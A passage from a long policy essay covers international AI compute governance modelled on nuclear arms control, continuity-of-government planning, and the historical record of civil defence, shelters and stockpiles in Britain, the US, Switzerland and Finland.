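All such plans depend on tools for checking chips and training that, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, are not yet reliable enough for a treaty. In the nuclear case, the Los Alamos laboratory started its programme to develop safeguards instruments only in the mid-1960s, several years after the IAEA opened. An AI agency could likewise open before all its tools were ready, but it should not claim to certify more than it can measure, because a misleading clean record, like Iraq's before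 1991, is worse than no record.

A more serious objection is that international control develops too slowly. The IAEA came 11 years after Baruch's speech, the NPT 11 years after that, and the Additional Protocol another 29 years later. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) raises this problem and adds that the industry might capture its own regulator. It suggests a body that combines checks built into chips with outside audits when governments dispute the results. The built-in checks could keep pace better than inspectors, but only if governments can change the rules without negotiating a new treaty.

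### Building it together

A few scholars want to revive the idea behind the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues think emerging technologies may need international control of similar scope, although they admit that governments would have to give up much of their sovereignty. One international laboratory would develop the most powerful AI, and countries would agree not to build rivals to it. The laboratory would have less reason to rush, and all its members could see the safety tests.

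The 1946 plan addressed the fear of collapse by spreading the plants across countries. That would be harder with AI, because a government could copy the laboratory's entire model, while seizing a reactor would have gained it only one reactor. The laboratory would also have to take over work that private companies already sell to millions of customers, whereas the American government owned its bomb plants in 1946. Joint development is therefore more plausible for safety research, where a leak does less harm, than for building the most powerful systems.

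### Another non-proliferation bargain

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal (2024) adapts Eisenhower's programme and the NPT. Participating countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and keep key inputs such as advanced chips from countries that refused to join. India's reactor suggests that sharing access to models over the internet is safer than sharing chips, because a member can divert chips to other uses but can lose its access to a model if it breaks the rules.

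Critics expect such a club to divide the world into owners and customers, and many countries already make a similar complaint about the NPT. Those countries would give up more under an AI agreement. In 1968 most governments renounced a weapon they neither had nor needed, but AI already has uses across their economies. Its value also rises gradually, as Horowitz and Kahn argue, so no single event like a nuclear test separates the two classes of member. Most countries would give up much less if the agreement limited only the largest training projects, because few could afford one anyway.

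The division also affects the leading powers. In a 2025 RAND report summarised by Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed to lock in American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. On this reading, the United States and China are unlikely to agree on AI until they share an idea of what stability would look like.

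The comparison is persuasive about unequal terms, since China is as unlikely as Stalin was to accept a freeze that leaves the United States ahead. The need for mutual vulnerability before an agreement is less clear. By 1968 the superpowers also feared other countries' bombs, and that fear explains more of the NPT's terms. Waiting is also risky, since the world had nearly 40,000 nuclear warheads by the time the treaty was ready.

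A comparable fear about AI may already exist. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon argues that advanced AI could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more people. If he is right, Washington and Beijing have a reason to keep such systems from third parties even while they compete with each other.

### The proposals of 2026

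*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four set limits on training, measured in arithmetic operations, while the other four deal with verification and leave the limit open. The strictest ban starts at 10²⁴ operations and the loosest at 10²⁷. If one advanced chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 1,000 chips would reach the lower limit in a month, and 100,000 chips would reach the higher one in almost ten months. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the strictest ban would stop developers from training a new model on that scale.

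That limit comes from MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its members would track chips from the factory. They could respond to violations with sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of the offender's project. Such disruption would raise Baruch's problem again. A coalition could probably disrupt a project in a small country, but doing so against a nuclear power would carry the same risks as the sabotage that MIRI has criticised as a deterrent.

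The draft would also restrict some research, since better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how inspectors could check this. It suggests that inspection would be somewhat easier because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and few people can advance the most capable systems. The second advantage may disappear as AI takes over more of the research. The consultants of 1946 wanted to control uranium partly so that scientists could talk freely. Policing research would give up that benefit and require inspectors to judge what people are working on, a problem much closer to the Biological Weapons Convention's than to the IAEA's.

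The leading governments have shown little interest in anything so strict. The National Institute for Public Policy describes the United States as publicly committed to winning the AI race. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, which would coordinate policy but have no inspectors like the IAEA's. The two countries' new dialogue could start with the kind of shared interest that produced the NPT, such as keeping AI that can help design pathogens away from terrorists. Each could restrict its own companies without waiting for the other to reveal its most advanced work. But since developers in both countries publish model weights, both governments would first have to decide which models are too dangerous to publish.

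## What can continuity-of-government plans protect against?

Treaties and threats could not rule out an attack, so governments also planned how to keep governing after one. Continuity of government means keeping lawful authority working when a country loses its leaders or its capital. Official summaries on The Black Vault, a website of declassified documents, distinguish it from continuity of operations, which keeps a single department or office doing its essential work.

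A continuity plan has to settle who succeeds a dead or missing leader, where the successors work, how they communicate, and which legal powers they hold. A gap in any of the four can make the others useless. For example, a lawful successor in a deep bunker can't govern without a way to communicate with people outside.

### Who takes over?

Harry Truman became president when Roosevelt died in April 1945, which left the vice-presidency vacant. Under the law at the time, the secretary of state was next in line, followed by other cabinet members. Truman thought it undemocratic that he could in effect appoint his own successor. At his urging, Congress passed the Presidential Succession Act of 1947, which put the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, usually a very senior senator, ahead of the cabinet. The line of succession now has 18 places.

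Nearly everyone in the presidential line of succession works in Washington, so one bomb could kill them all. For this reason one cabinet member, the "designated survivor", stays away when the president addresses Congress. The succession law could also cause a dispute during a crisis, because a newly elected Speaker could displace a cabinet member already acting as president. Some constitutional lawyers also think members of Congress shouldn't be in the line.

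The 25th Amendment, ratified in 1967, covers a president who is alive but unable to work. He can temporarily hand his powers to the vice-president, or the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet can declare him unable to serve. When a gunman wounded President Reagan in March 1981, confusion followed even though no other leader was hurt and Washington was undamaged. Reagan's lawyers drew up the papers for a transfer, but nobody signed them. Vice-President Bush was on an aircraft from Texas. Secretary of State Alexander Haig told reporters that he was in control at the White House, though the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate were both ahead of him in the line of succession.

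Congress would be harder to replace than the president, because House vacancies can be filled only by election. A 2005 law requires states to hold special elections within 49 days if more than 100 seats fall vacant. Until then, a few survivors might have to act as the whole House.

### From twelve hours to fifteen minutes

In the early Cold War, the US government dug a command post into Raven Rock, a mountain in Pennsylvania, to replace the Pentagon if an attack destroyed it. The president and cabinet were to go to Mount Weather in Virginia, about 80 minutes from Washington. Between 1958 and 1962, the government also built a bunker for Congress, with a meeting hall for each chamber, beneath the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia.

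The journalist Garrett Graff, who wrote a history of these plans, explained their logic in a talk summarised by the Aspen Institute. In the 1940s and early 1950s, officials expected up to 12 hours' warning of a bomber attack and thought the country could lose a dozen cities and recover. Missiles cut the warning to about 15 minutes, too little time for the president to drive to Mount Weather. The Greenbrier, several hours away by road, was useful only if Congress left before an attack began. Leaving early is also risky, because an enemy may take an evacuation as a sign that the country is about to strike.

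The air force put commanders in the air instead. From February 1961 to July 1990, it kept an aircraft flying at all times with a general on board who could send orders if the bomber force's headquarters was destroyed. According to Graff, another aircraft stands ready in Nebraska to take off within 12 to 15 minutes and meet the president, and it can stay up for three days. Take-off alone could therefore use up the whole warning time. Such aircraft are well suited to preserving control of nuclear weapons, because that takes only a small staff and a radio, but they can do little to organise food or medical care on the ground.

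Britain expected only about four minutes' warning. In the late 1950s it planned to send some 4,000 officials to a converted quarry at Corsham, in Wiltshire, before war began. In 1968 it switched to a plan for scattering small groups of ministers and officials around the country. Suppose an enemy has a 10 per cent chance of destroying one strong bunker and a 50 per cent chance of destroying each of ten weaker hiding places. If the outcomes of the ten attacks are independent, the chance of losing every group is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. But several groups may survive without knowing about each other, so they need an agreed order of precedence and a way to make contact.

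### Britain's commissioners and War Book

Britain had already planned for a scattered government in 1939, when it divided the country into twelve civil defence regions and appointed a commissioner for each. If bombing or invasion cut a region off from London, its commissioner would take over the government's full powers there. No region was ever cut off, so the commissioners mostly coordinated rescue and repair. Many councils resented having unelected commissioners, and the government abolished the posts in 1945. Still, the arrangement had a strength, since a commissioner could act without waiting for a message from a capital that might have been destroyed.

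The War Book listed what each department had to do, and in what order, as the country moved from peace to war. *War Books to be rewritten by the end of this year* (Allison, 2026) reports that its measures included requisitioning ships, censoring news and calling up reserves. Officials had kept versions of it since 1911. *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* (Mason, 2026) describes how every department had its own checklists, staff rosters and step-by-step instructions by 1939. Parliament passed emergency powers on 24 August, and within days of the declaration of war the government had ministries of food, information and economic warfare.

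The War Book's planners had assumed that people who had never dealt with it could operate it when the time came. Ronald Wells, a Home Office civil servant who helped prepare it from 1935, wrote that this "proved to be fallacious". Mason adds that ministers could not manage the measures without knowing how they depended on one another. The advance work surely saved Britain weeks of improvisation, but a secret manual is of limited use to officials who have not read it before war breaks out.

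### Orders waiting for a signature

In the 1950s, Eisenhower's officials began drafting presidential emergency action documents, which are orders and proclamations that a president can sign as soon as a catastrophe happens. The government has never published one. Declassified papers about the early drafts show that the orders would have imposed censorship, suspended the right to challenge detention in court, and let officials detain people they considered dangerous. In 1958 Eisenhower also sent letters appointing ten people, several of them businessmen, to run emergency agencies after an attack. Frank Stanton, the president of the broadcaster CBS, would have taken charge of communications.

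Lawyers will probably write a better emergency order if they draft it calmly, years ahead, than if they draft it in a bunker. The danger is that a president could use an order designed for the aftermath of a nuclear war in a much smaller emergency. Officials have kept revising these prepared orders, which filled more than 50 documents in the late 2010s.

### What went wrong in practice

In June 1955 Eisenhower and about 15,000 federal employees left Washington for an exercise called Operation Alert. When he received simulated reports of millions of casualties, he declared martial law as part of the exercise. This surprised his civil defence officials, who had planned for civilian agencies to run the recovery, and it exposed a disagreement about legal powers that nobody had noticed in the written plans. In 1977 Carter's adviser Brzezinski ordered a surprise rehearsal of the president's evacuation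 by helicopter, and the helicopter arrived far behind schedule.

The first large evacuation of American leaders outside an exercise came on 11 September 2001. Graff says President Bush and Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld were nearly impossible to reach during the first hour. Bush was travelling, and his calls from Air Force One kept cutting out. Rumsfeld was outside the Pentagon helping the injured while his staff left for Raven Rock. Vice-President Cheney, in a shelter under the White House, passed on permission to shoot down hijacked aircraft, but the last of them had already crashed. Commanders never relayed the order to the fighter pilots over Washington. Robert Byrd, the 83-year-old president pro tempore and third in line to the presidency, went home instead of to a secure site.

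The plan failed mainly in its communications that morning, since the president was alive and the bunkers were intact. The government has since kept staff in the bunkers around the clock. Graff thinks this guarantees that somebody will survive, though "we may not be happy with what the government ends up looking like".

### Keeping the country running

Hydrogen bombs raised the question of what surviving leaders would have left to govern. In *System Vulnerability and the Problem of National Survival*, published in Limn, Stephen Collier and Andrew Lakoff describe how American planners in the 1950s turned their attention to the systems that everyone depends on, such as power, fuel, food and telephones. The work began in the Office of Defense Mobilization, whose computer tapes held details of about 20,000 factories, the 400 largest power stations and the population of 25,000 places. With this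 data, planners could simulate an attack and add up the damage.

Arthur Flemming, who headed the office, admitted that this calculation showed which factories a bomb would destroy but not how much production the country would lose, because a factory may depend on a long chain of suppliers. Walmer Strope, a naval analyst, told Congress in 1956, for example, that a dry dock might withstand a blast of 50 pounds per square inch but would be useless if the power plant beside it could withstand only five.

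As an example of this "weak-link" analysis, suppose a waterworks has a 90 per cent chance of surviving an attack, its power supply 40 per cent and its control system 50 per cent. If the three are independent, the chance that water still flows afterwards is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 18 per cent. Making the waterworks indestructible would raise that only to 20 per cent, while doubling the power supply's chance of survival would raise it to 36 per cent.

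By 1962 the Office of Emergency Planning had inherited this work, along with a computer model of thousands of linked economic activities. Its director, Edward McDermott, described its concerns as food, fuel, transport, telecommunications and constitutional government. Nobody knows whether the model would have helped much after a nuclear war, but its premise that economic activities depend on one another has held up well in smaller disasters. When a cold spell hit Texas in February 2021, power companies trying to save the grid cut electricity to some of the gas facilities that supplied the power stations. Many owners had never registered these facilities as critical. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm.

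### A pandemic turns the bunker into a hazard

Gathering leaders in an underground bunker protects them from blast but makes it easier for them to infect each other. If each of 30 people has a 2 per cent chance of arriving infected, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent. In October 2020 most of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had to quarantine after meeting with an admiral who then tested positive for COVID-19. That spring the military had used its bunker at Cheyenne Mountain, in Colorado, more sensibly, isolating some of its warning crews there from the others so that one infection could not disable them all.

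Succession rules matter in a pandemic too. On 6 April 2020 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, went into intensive care. The foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, stood in at Johnson's request, but Britain had no law on who would become prime minister if Johnson died.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several legislatures met or voted remotely. Brazil's Senate held a remote vote on 20 March 2020, and members of the European Parliament voted by email six days later. From 22 April, the House of Commons let up to 120 members join by video while about 50 sat in the chamber, and in May members voted online for the first time. The UK government soon let the arrangement lapse, and on 2 June MPs stood two metres apart in a long queue to vote in person. The US House allowed absent members to vote through a colleague from May 2020 until January 2023. Its Republican leader sued to stop this, but the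 courts declined to intervene. The US Senate never allowed remote votes on the floor.

The technology already existed, but arguments over rules caused the delay. A legislature can settle those arguments before the next pandemic, at almost no cost, by adopting a rule that takes effect when members can't safely meet.

### When the buildings stand but nothing works

A cyberattack or software failure can leave people able to meet but unable to telephone, the reverse of the problem during the 2020 pandemic. In July 2022 a faulty network update at Rogers, a Canadian telecommunications company, cut off about 12 million customers, some emergency calls and much of the country's card-payment system. Rogers' engineers struggled to coordinate repairs because their own phones used the network that had failed.

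A backup site doesn't protect against a software failure if it runs the same software as the main site. In July 2024 a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. A government that used one AI model for routine work in many departments would create a similar weakness. It would need staff who could still do the work themselves, and a way to switch the model off without stopping the service.

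Ukraine provides two examples of useful preparation. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers, and crews restored it within hours by driving to substations and working the switches by hand. In February 2022, days before the Russian invasion, Ukraine changed its law to allow government data to be stored abroad, so ministries could keep their records even if missiles hit the computers in Kyiv.

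Officials also need to know that an order is real. In March 2022 hackers put out a fake video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. The fake was clumsy, and Zelensky quickly answered with a real video. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) warns that such AI forgeries are now highly realistic. A successor whom few people recognise would be easier to imitate than Zelensky, and might be unable to deny a fake if the usual networks were down. Codes agreed in advance, like those that confirm nuclear orders, would help other parts of government verify orders too.

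### What Congress asked for in 2022

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, passed in December 2022, brought American planning closer to the approach of the 1950s. It required the Department of Homeland Security to assess the chance and consequences of global catastrophes over the next 30 years, and to add a strategy for meeting people's basic needs to the government's emergency plans.

The U.S. Code requires planners to assume for this strategy that power, transport, communications, health care and water have failed, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the armed forces are too busy to help. These assumptions are a valuable check on ordinary disaster plans, which rely on help from an undamaged neighbour.

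The first risk assessment was due to Congress by 23 December 2023, according to the text of the law reproduced by PolicyRisk. The department published the assessment, which RAND researchers carried out, about ten months late, around the end of October 2024 (The Honest Broker, *Global Existential Risks*, 13 November 2024). The law set no deadline for the strategy. A national exercise to test the strategy is due within a year after it is completed, and a report to Congress is due within a year after the exercise, so a delay in the strategy delays both. It is unclear whether the department has completed the strategy.

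Congress also dropped the part of the bill that dealt most directly with continuity of government. The bill, as described in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), would have required an unclassified report on whether continuity plans were adequate for each risk. The final law also omits the bill's requirement to make the strategy for basic needs public.

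### Britain writes a new War Book

Britain's War Book lost importance after the Cold War, and officials last updated it in 2004, according to Defence Online (2026). Interest revived after Russia invaded Ukraine. In April 2026 the chief of the defence staff, Sir Richard Knighton, confirmed that the government was writing a new War Book suited to modern society and infrastructure. In September a defence minister told Parliament that the government would finish it by the end of the year.

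The government plans to test the new War Book in 2027 with Operation Albiston Shadow, an exercise lasting several days and involving ministers and hundreds of officials. UK Defence Journal's *UK to hold largest home defence exercise in decades* quotes the announcement by Darren Jones, chief secretary to the prime minister. The exercise will focus on attacks short of open war, which Manx Radio's *UK will run the biggest home defence exercise in decades next year* says could include cyberattacks, sabotage or assassinations. This is a better choice than rehearsing for a war like the one that began in 1939. The exercise should also show whether officials can use the book, the subject of Wells's main complaint.

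Deciding when to open the new book is harder. In 1939 ministers could see war approaching and start the measures in order. Mason points out that if an enemy begins with sabotage and disinformation, there may never be a recognisable last week of peace. The new book will therefore need measures that officials can start separately, on uncertain evidence, and reverse if they turn out to be wrong.

Planners also have to prepare for more than one version of a danger. The Cabinet Office says that Britain's worst-case pandemic scenario was based on influenza before COVID-19 and now covers all five routes by which diseases spread.

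### Which parts fit any danger?

| Part of the plan | Missile attack | Pandemic | Cyberattack or AI failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of succession | Essential, if successors are far apart | Essential, especially rules on incapacity | Seldom needed |
| Bunkers | Useful only to people already inside | Harmful if they bring people together | Little use |
| Separate communications | Essential | Ordinary networks usually suffice | Essential |
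| Orders drafted in advance | Useful | Useful if written for disease | Useful if people can confirm they are genuine |
| Protection of vital systems | Helps away from the worst damage | Depends on having healthy staff | The main defence |

Clear succession, independent communications and protection for vital systems are useful against almost any threat. Evacuating leaders to a distant bunker helps mainly against a slow bomber attack on the capital. Dispersal is more widely useful because a single bomb or infection is less likely to reach every group, but a software fault will still affect them all if they use the same computers. Orders prepared for one danger are useful against another only if somebody rewrites them.

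Even the best continuity plan does little to protect the public directly. That takes shelters and stocks of food and medicine, and Graff thinks the American government largely gave up hope of protecting civilians this way after the Cuban missile crisis.

### Can legislators check a secret plan?

Some of the secrecy is necessary, since an enemy who knows where successors will go can target them there. In 1963 British activists calling themselves Spies for Peace broke into a regional government bunker near Reading and published a list of such sites. When the *Washington Post* revealed the Greenbrier bunker in 1992, the government closed it.

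But officials have also kept secrets from people whose job is to check them. In 2007 the White House refused to show the classified part of its continuity plan to Peter DeFazio, a congressman on the Homeland Security Committee with clearance to read secret documents. When an MP asked in January 2026 whether Britain would prepare a new War Book, Jarvis (2026), in *Emergencies*, replied with a general account of home defence planning. Asked in April about progress, Jarvis began by saying that Britain had well-developed plans for a wide range of events. According to Legis1, the US government doesn't publish the results of its national exercises. Auditors found in 2020 that the Federal Emergency Management Agency had no formal system for tracking whether anyone acted on the lessons from exercises, though it has since introduced one.

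The objection is strongest against secret legal powers. A censorship order would work just as well if legislators had read the draft, whereas a bunker's location loses its value if the enemy learns it. Mason proposes keeping the War Book's text secret while debating its principles openly. Parliament could debate them alongside the planned Defence Readiness Bill, which he expects no earlier than 2027. In the United States, small congressional committees already receive secret notice of covert operations abroad. They could read the presidential emergency action documents under the same rules, and at least confirm that the orders match current law and have been tested in an exercise.

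## Did civil defence and stockpiles save lives?

The best record of civil defence comes from Britain in 1939–45, because the country spent years preparing for air raids and then suffered them. No country has been through a full nuclear war, so claims about how well civil defence would work in one rest mostly on calculation.

### A forecast ten times too high

In 1937 British planners assumed that German bombers would attack for sixty days, killing 600,000 people and injuring 1.2 million. *The Expected Consequences*, by Richard Titmuss, the official historian of the wartime social services, traces this estimate to a single figure of 50 casualties per ton of bombs, which the Air Staff had worked out in 1924 from the raids of 1917–18. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments didn't know where the figure came from, but they kept using it in their estimates. Others later preferred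 72 casualties per ton, because 42 tons of bombs had reportedly caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona in March 1938.

Bombs and rockets killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the war, compared with a prewar forecast of 600,000 deaths. In *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss puts the actual rate in the large cities in 1940–41 at 15 to 20 casualties per ton of bombs, which was also below the forecast. He thinks protection may explain part of the difference. Germany also waited a year before its mass raids, and the forecast rested on poor evidence. Nobody can tell how much each of these factors contributed, so the gap between the forecast and the actual death toll is not a measure of the lives that civil defence saved.

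The forecast also led officials to prepare for the wrong problem. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health issued a million burial forms to local authorities, and a group of psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. But for every civilian killed, 35 people lost the use of their homes. About 2.25 million people were homeless at some point before the main raids ended in June 1941, and the authorities had made few plans for homeless people.

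### Trains out, trains back

The British government began moving people out of the cities on 1 September 1939, two days before it declared war. *Child Evacuees in the Second World War* (2019) gives the total as more than 1.5 million, including 800,000 children. Families could choose whether to go, and official figures in The National Archives' *The evacuation of September 1939* show that about half of the people the scheme catered for left.

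No bombs fell on the cities in autumn 1939, and by January 1940 about 900,000 evacuees had gone home. To discourage more returns, the Ministry of Health put up posters of Hitler whispering "Take them back!" to a mother in the countryside. When the heavy raids began in September 1940, more than half a million school-age children were in London. Another 1.25 million people left the cities during the Blitz of 1940–41.

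The historian Richard Overy estimates that bombing killed 0.23 per cent of London's population. At that rate, keeping half a million children out of the city could have saved roughly 1,150 lives. But some evacuees lived with cruel or indifferent hosts, and many suffered from being separated from their families. Hosts complained of bed-wetting, which may have come from the shock of the move.

The evacuation planners managed the departure well but couldn't keep people away through a year with no obvious danger. Titmuss found that casualty rates in London fell steeply even a few miles from the centre. Moving children a shorter distance, so that their parents could visit, might therefore have protected more of them for longer.

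### Who was in the shelters?

Before the war the government distributed 1.5 million Anderson shelters, small steel huts that a household half-buried in the garden, according to the RAF Museum's *Air Raid Shelter Protection*. Families in crowded streets near the docks often had neither a garden nor a cellar. Councils gave them trenches and brick street shelters, according to an article by Overy reprinted in *The Blitz*. Trenches flooded, and some street shelters had concrete roofs that crushed the people inside when the walls gave way. By spring 1941 people were using only 7 or 8 per cent of the places in either kind of shelter during raids.

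*Britain Can Take It* cites an official census from early November 1940, in which 40 per cent of people slept in a shelter, most of them at home, and 4 per cent slept in the Underground stations shown in so many photographs. In December, 24 per cent of people in the London region slept in shelters, according to British Official Wireless' *Raid Shelters*. Overy also reports a survey in which the government scientist Solly Zuckerman found that 51 per cent of families who stayed in the cities did not or could not shelter.

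If a shelter halved a person's risk of death and 40 per cent of people used one, the Blitz, which killed 41,480 people, would have killed about 52,000 without shelters. Shelters would therefore have saved roughly 10,000 lives. On the same assumptions, persuading everyone else to use a shelter would have saved about 15,500 more, a larger number than the shelters actually saved.

The weak point is the assumption that a shelter halved the risk, which the wartime evidence doesn't establish. *Morrison shelters* reports on the steel cage that families used indoors as a table. In 44 severely damaged houses, only 3 of 136 people died, but we don't know how many would have died in the same houses without one. In 1945 officials studied every shelter within 170 feet of a flying-bomb explosion in Wandsworth (Ministry of Home Security, *The relative effectiveness of various types of shelters against flying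 bomb attacks*). Because they didn't select only the luckiest escapes, their results can be used to compare types of shelter. To measure lives saved, investigators would also need to count the people nearby who were not in shelters.

Overy blames poor shelters and lax habits for many avoidable deaths. He notes that in 1940–41 it took ten tonnes of British bombs to kill one German, but only 1.3 tonnes of German bombs to kill one Briton. Germany did make people shelter, but Overy admits that much of the difference arose because British crews missed the towns altogether. His evidence about the brick shelters is stronger than this comparison. Shelters could also be dangerous themselves. *The Bethnal Green Shelter Disaster* describes how 173 people died in a crush on the stairs of a shelter at Bethnal Green in March 1943, the greatest loss of life at any British shelter in the war.

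### Half the imports

Britain bought almost two-thirds of its food abroad before the war. National Geographic's *The radical wartime diet that saved Britain in World War II* reports that imports fell from about 22 million tons a year to 11.5 million. The government began rationing bacon, butter and sugar in January 1940, and later rationed much else. Each household registered with a shop, and officials supplied the shop according to its number of customers, so people could count on getting their rations.

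Officials did not ration bread during the war, but they changed how it was made. The British Geriatrics Society's *As We Once Were* describes rules that required millers to use at least 80 per cent of the grain. If they had been using 70 per cent, the same wheat would yield a seventh more flour. Bakers' flour also contained added calcium because milk and cheese were scarce.

Rationing prevented hunger in Britain after the country lost half its food imports, which is clearer evidence of success than anyone has for the shelters. Measurements of nutrition are more mixed than National Geographic suggests when it calls the wartime diet the healthiest the British had ever eaten. Researchers on the Oxford Nutrition Survey tested pregnant women before and after the government introduced supplements. The share with low vitamin C fell from 78 to 20 per cent and the share with low vitamin A from 63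 to 38 per cent, but protein and iron levels declined (*Nutritional research in World War 2*). Infant mortality rose in 1940 and 1941 before falling below its pre-war level. Rationing was not the only reason poor families ate better, since full employment and higher wages also helped.

### What the hydrogen bomb changed

The distance at which a bomb wrecks houses grows with the cube root of its explosive power. A ten-megaton hydrogen bomb is about 670 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, so it wrecks houses about nine times as far away, over an area about 76 times as large. Moving a child a few miles out of London would no longer help. In 1955 a secret British report by the civil servant William Strath estimated that ten such bombs would kill about 12 million people in Britain.

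Fallout made distant places dangerous too. A bomb that explodes near the ground sucks up earth, which comes down as radioactive dust. An American test in March 1954 dropped this dust on a Japanese fishing boat about 130 kilometres away, and one of its crew died.

Fallout weakens quickly. As a rule of thumb, the radiation drops to a tenth each time the hours since the explosion increase sevenfold. A level of 1,000 after one hour falls to about 100 after seven hours, 10 after two days and 1 after two weeks. A cellar that lets in one-fortieth of the radiation would cut a dose of 10 sieverts, which is almost always fatal, to 0.25, which rarely causes immediate illness. A plain cellar with food and water for two weeks can therefore save lives outside the blast zone.

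British officials gave people practical jobs partly to avert panic. British Online Archives' *Civil Defence is Common Sense* describes a leaflet on the hydrogen bomb that suggested preparing a refuge room, digging a trench or whitewashing the windows. Most people in a target area had little chance of surviving whatever they did.

### Plans that reassure

American planners first hoped to empty the cities before the bombers arrived, but missiles left no time for that. In 1961 President Kennedy got about $208 million from Congress to mark and stock fallout shelters in existing buildings. His officials also encouraged families to build their own, but few did. In the late 1970s the government returned to evacuation under the name "crisis relocation". The plan was for about 145 million people to drive from likely targets to small towns during several days of rising tension. The Federal Emergency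 Management Agency claimed that 80 per cent of Americans could survive a war this way. Many communities refused to take part, and the agency dropped the plan in the mid-1980s.

The British government's 1980 booklet *Protect and Survive* advised people to shelter at home rather than leave. Householders were to lean doors against an inside wall, pile bags of earth on them, and live beside this refuge for two weeks. Critics such as the historian E. P. Thompson thought the advice was meant to make nuclear war seem bearable. In 1982 the government abandoned a national civil defence exercise because so many councils refused to take part.

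In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke called civil defence plans for nuclear war "fantasy documents". He argues that when an organisation has to promise protection against something it has never faced, it writes a plan that makes the danger look manageable by comparing it to a familiar one. Planners treated evacuation before a nuclear war, for example, like evacuation before a hurricane. Clarke found the same habit in a plan to evacuate Long Island after a reactor accident and in oil companies' plans for a huge spill in Alaska. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there in 1989, crews recovered only a small part of the oil.

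Clarke's description fits crisis relocation very well. Unlike a storm, an enemy can respond to an evacuation by retargeting his missiles, or can take it as a sign of attack. *Protect and Survive* is harder to classify, because its advice about fallout was sound for a farmhouse in Wales and nearly worthless in central Birmingham, yet everyone was to get the same booklet.

Britain's evacuation plan of 1939 was as new as the later American plans to move city residents to small towns, but it moved more than a million people in a few days. Although its planners could not rehearse a war, they could test most of what the plan depended on by checking the railway timetable and counting spare bedrooms beforehand. The American plans depended on small towns feeding several times their own population for weeks, and nobody could show that this would work.

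### A place for everyone in Switzerland

Since 1963, Swiss law has required owners of new houses to include a shelter or pay towards a public one. The country now has about 370,000 shelters with room for some 9 million people, roughly its whole population. A typical shelter is a concrete cellar with an armoured door and an air filter, strong enough to withstand a blast that would flatten an ordinary house. An official estimate in 2006 valued all the shelters at nearly 12 billion francs, or about 1,400 francs per place. Owners paid most of that over the years, as part of the price of new buildings.

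The Swiss also tested their plans in 1987, when they tried to prepare a motorway tunnel in Lucerne as a shelter for 20,000 people. Volunteers couldn't set up all the beds in a week, and one of the doors would not close properly. The authorities later cut the shelter to a tenth of its size. Small cellar shelters avoid these problems, but families store wine and skis in them and have five days to clear them in a crisis, which is too long if a surprise attack gives only minutes of warning.

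Even so, the case for partial protection is good. Imagine a country in which 2 million people live where blast would kill them and 4 million live where fallout would be heavy. If half of the second group would die in the open but only a twentieth in cellars, using the cellars would save 1.8 million lives, even if it saved no one in the first group. Shelters could therefore prevent many deaths, although critics of *Protect and Survive* were right that no shelter makes nuclear war tolerable.

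Critics of shelters had two better objections: survivors need food when they come out, and a government that feels protected may take more risks. Switzerland partly solved the food problem by making importers and wholesalers keep several months' supply of basic foods, medicines and fuel. The objection about risk-taking applies much less to Switzerland, which was neutral, than to the superpowers.

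### Stocks that governments sold, and stocks that ran out

Several governments stockpiled food in case of nuclear war or a siege. Britain stored flour, sugar, fat and biscuits in depots around the country. West Berlin, which the Soviet Union had blockaded in 1948–49, held about six months' supplies. When the Cold War ended, Britain sold its stocks, Berlin sent much of its food to the Soviet Union as aid, and Sweden gradually closed its stores. Ending the stockpiles saved money, and for 25 years nobody had reason to regret it.

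The US Strategic National Stockpile, founded in 1999, holds medical supplies. During the 2009 influenza pandemic it distributed about 85 million N95 respirators, which are masks that filter fine particles, and it replaced few of them afterwards. It spent much of its budget on anthrax vaccine. In early 2020 it had about 12 million usable N95s and 30 million simpler masks, while officials thought a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion. Emergency orders could not fill that gap in the first weeks, when every country wanted the same masks.

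The Virginia Department of Emergency Management's *Civil Defense* nevertheless advises planners to buy supplies just in time instead of stockpiling them. That may work for a cyberattack, the danger it addresses, because undamaged factories elsewhere could still deliver, but it is poor advice for a pandemic or a world war.

Finland kept its stocks, and its National Emergency Supply Agency, set up in 1993, holds or pays for reserves that include about six months' grain and five months' fuel. A small energy levy funds these reserves, so their funding does not depend on the annual budget. Committees of food, energy, transport and health companies plan with the agency and share information about shortages.

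In March 2020 Finland's emergency supply agency opened its store of masks and sent them to hospitals. Many were old, but tests showed that they still worked. The agency then hurried to buy more, and a batch from China was unfit for hospitals. Its director resigned over the purchases. Finland handled the rushed buying no better than other countries did, but its stockpile gave it masks to distribute in the meantime.

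Keeping stocks fresh is easy if people use the goods every day. Suppose hospitals use 1 million masks a month and the store holds 6 million. If the hospitals always take the oldest, no mask stays in store for more than six months and none is wasted. With 600 million in store, the last would not be used for fifty years. A very large reserve therefore needs goods that last, or factories that can start production quickly.

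### The new booklets

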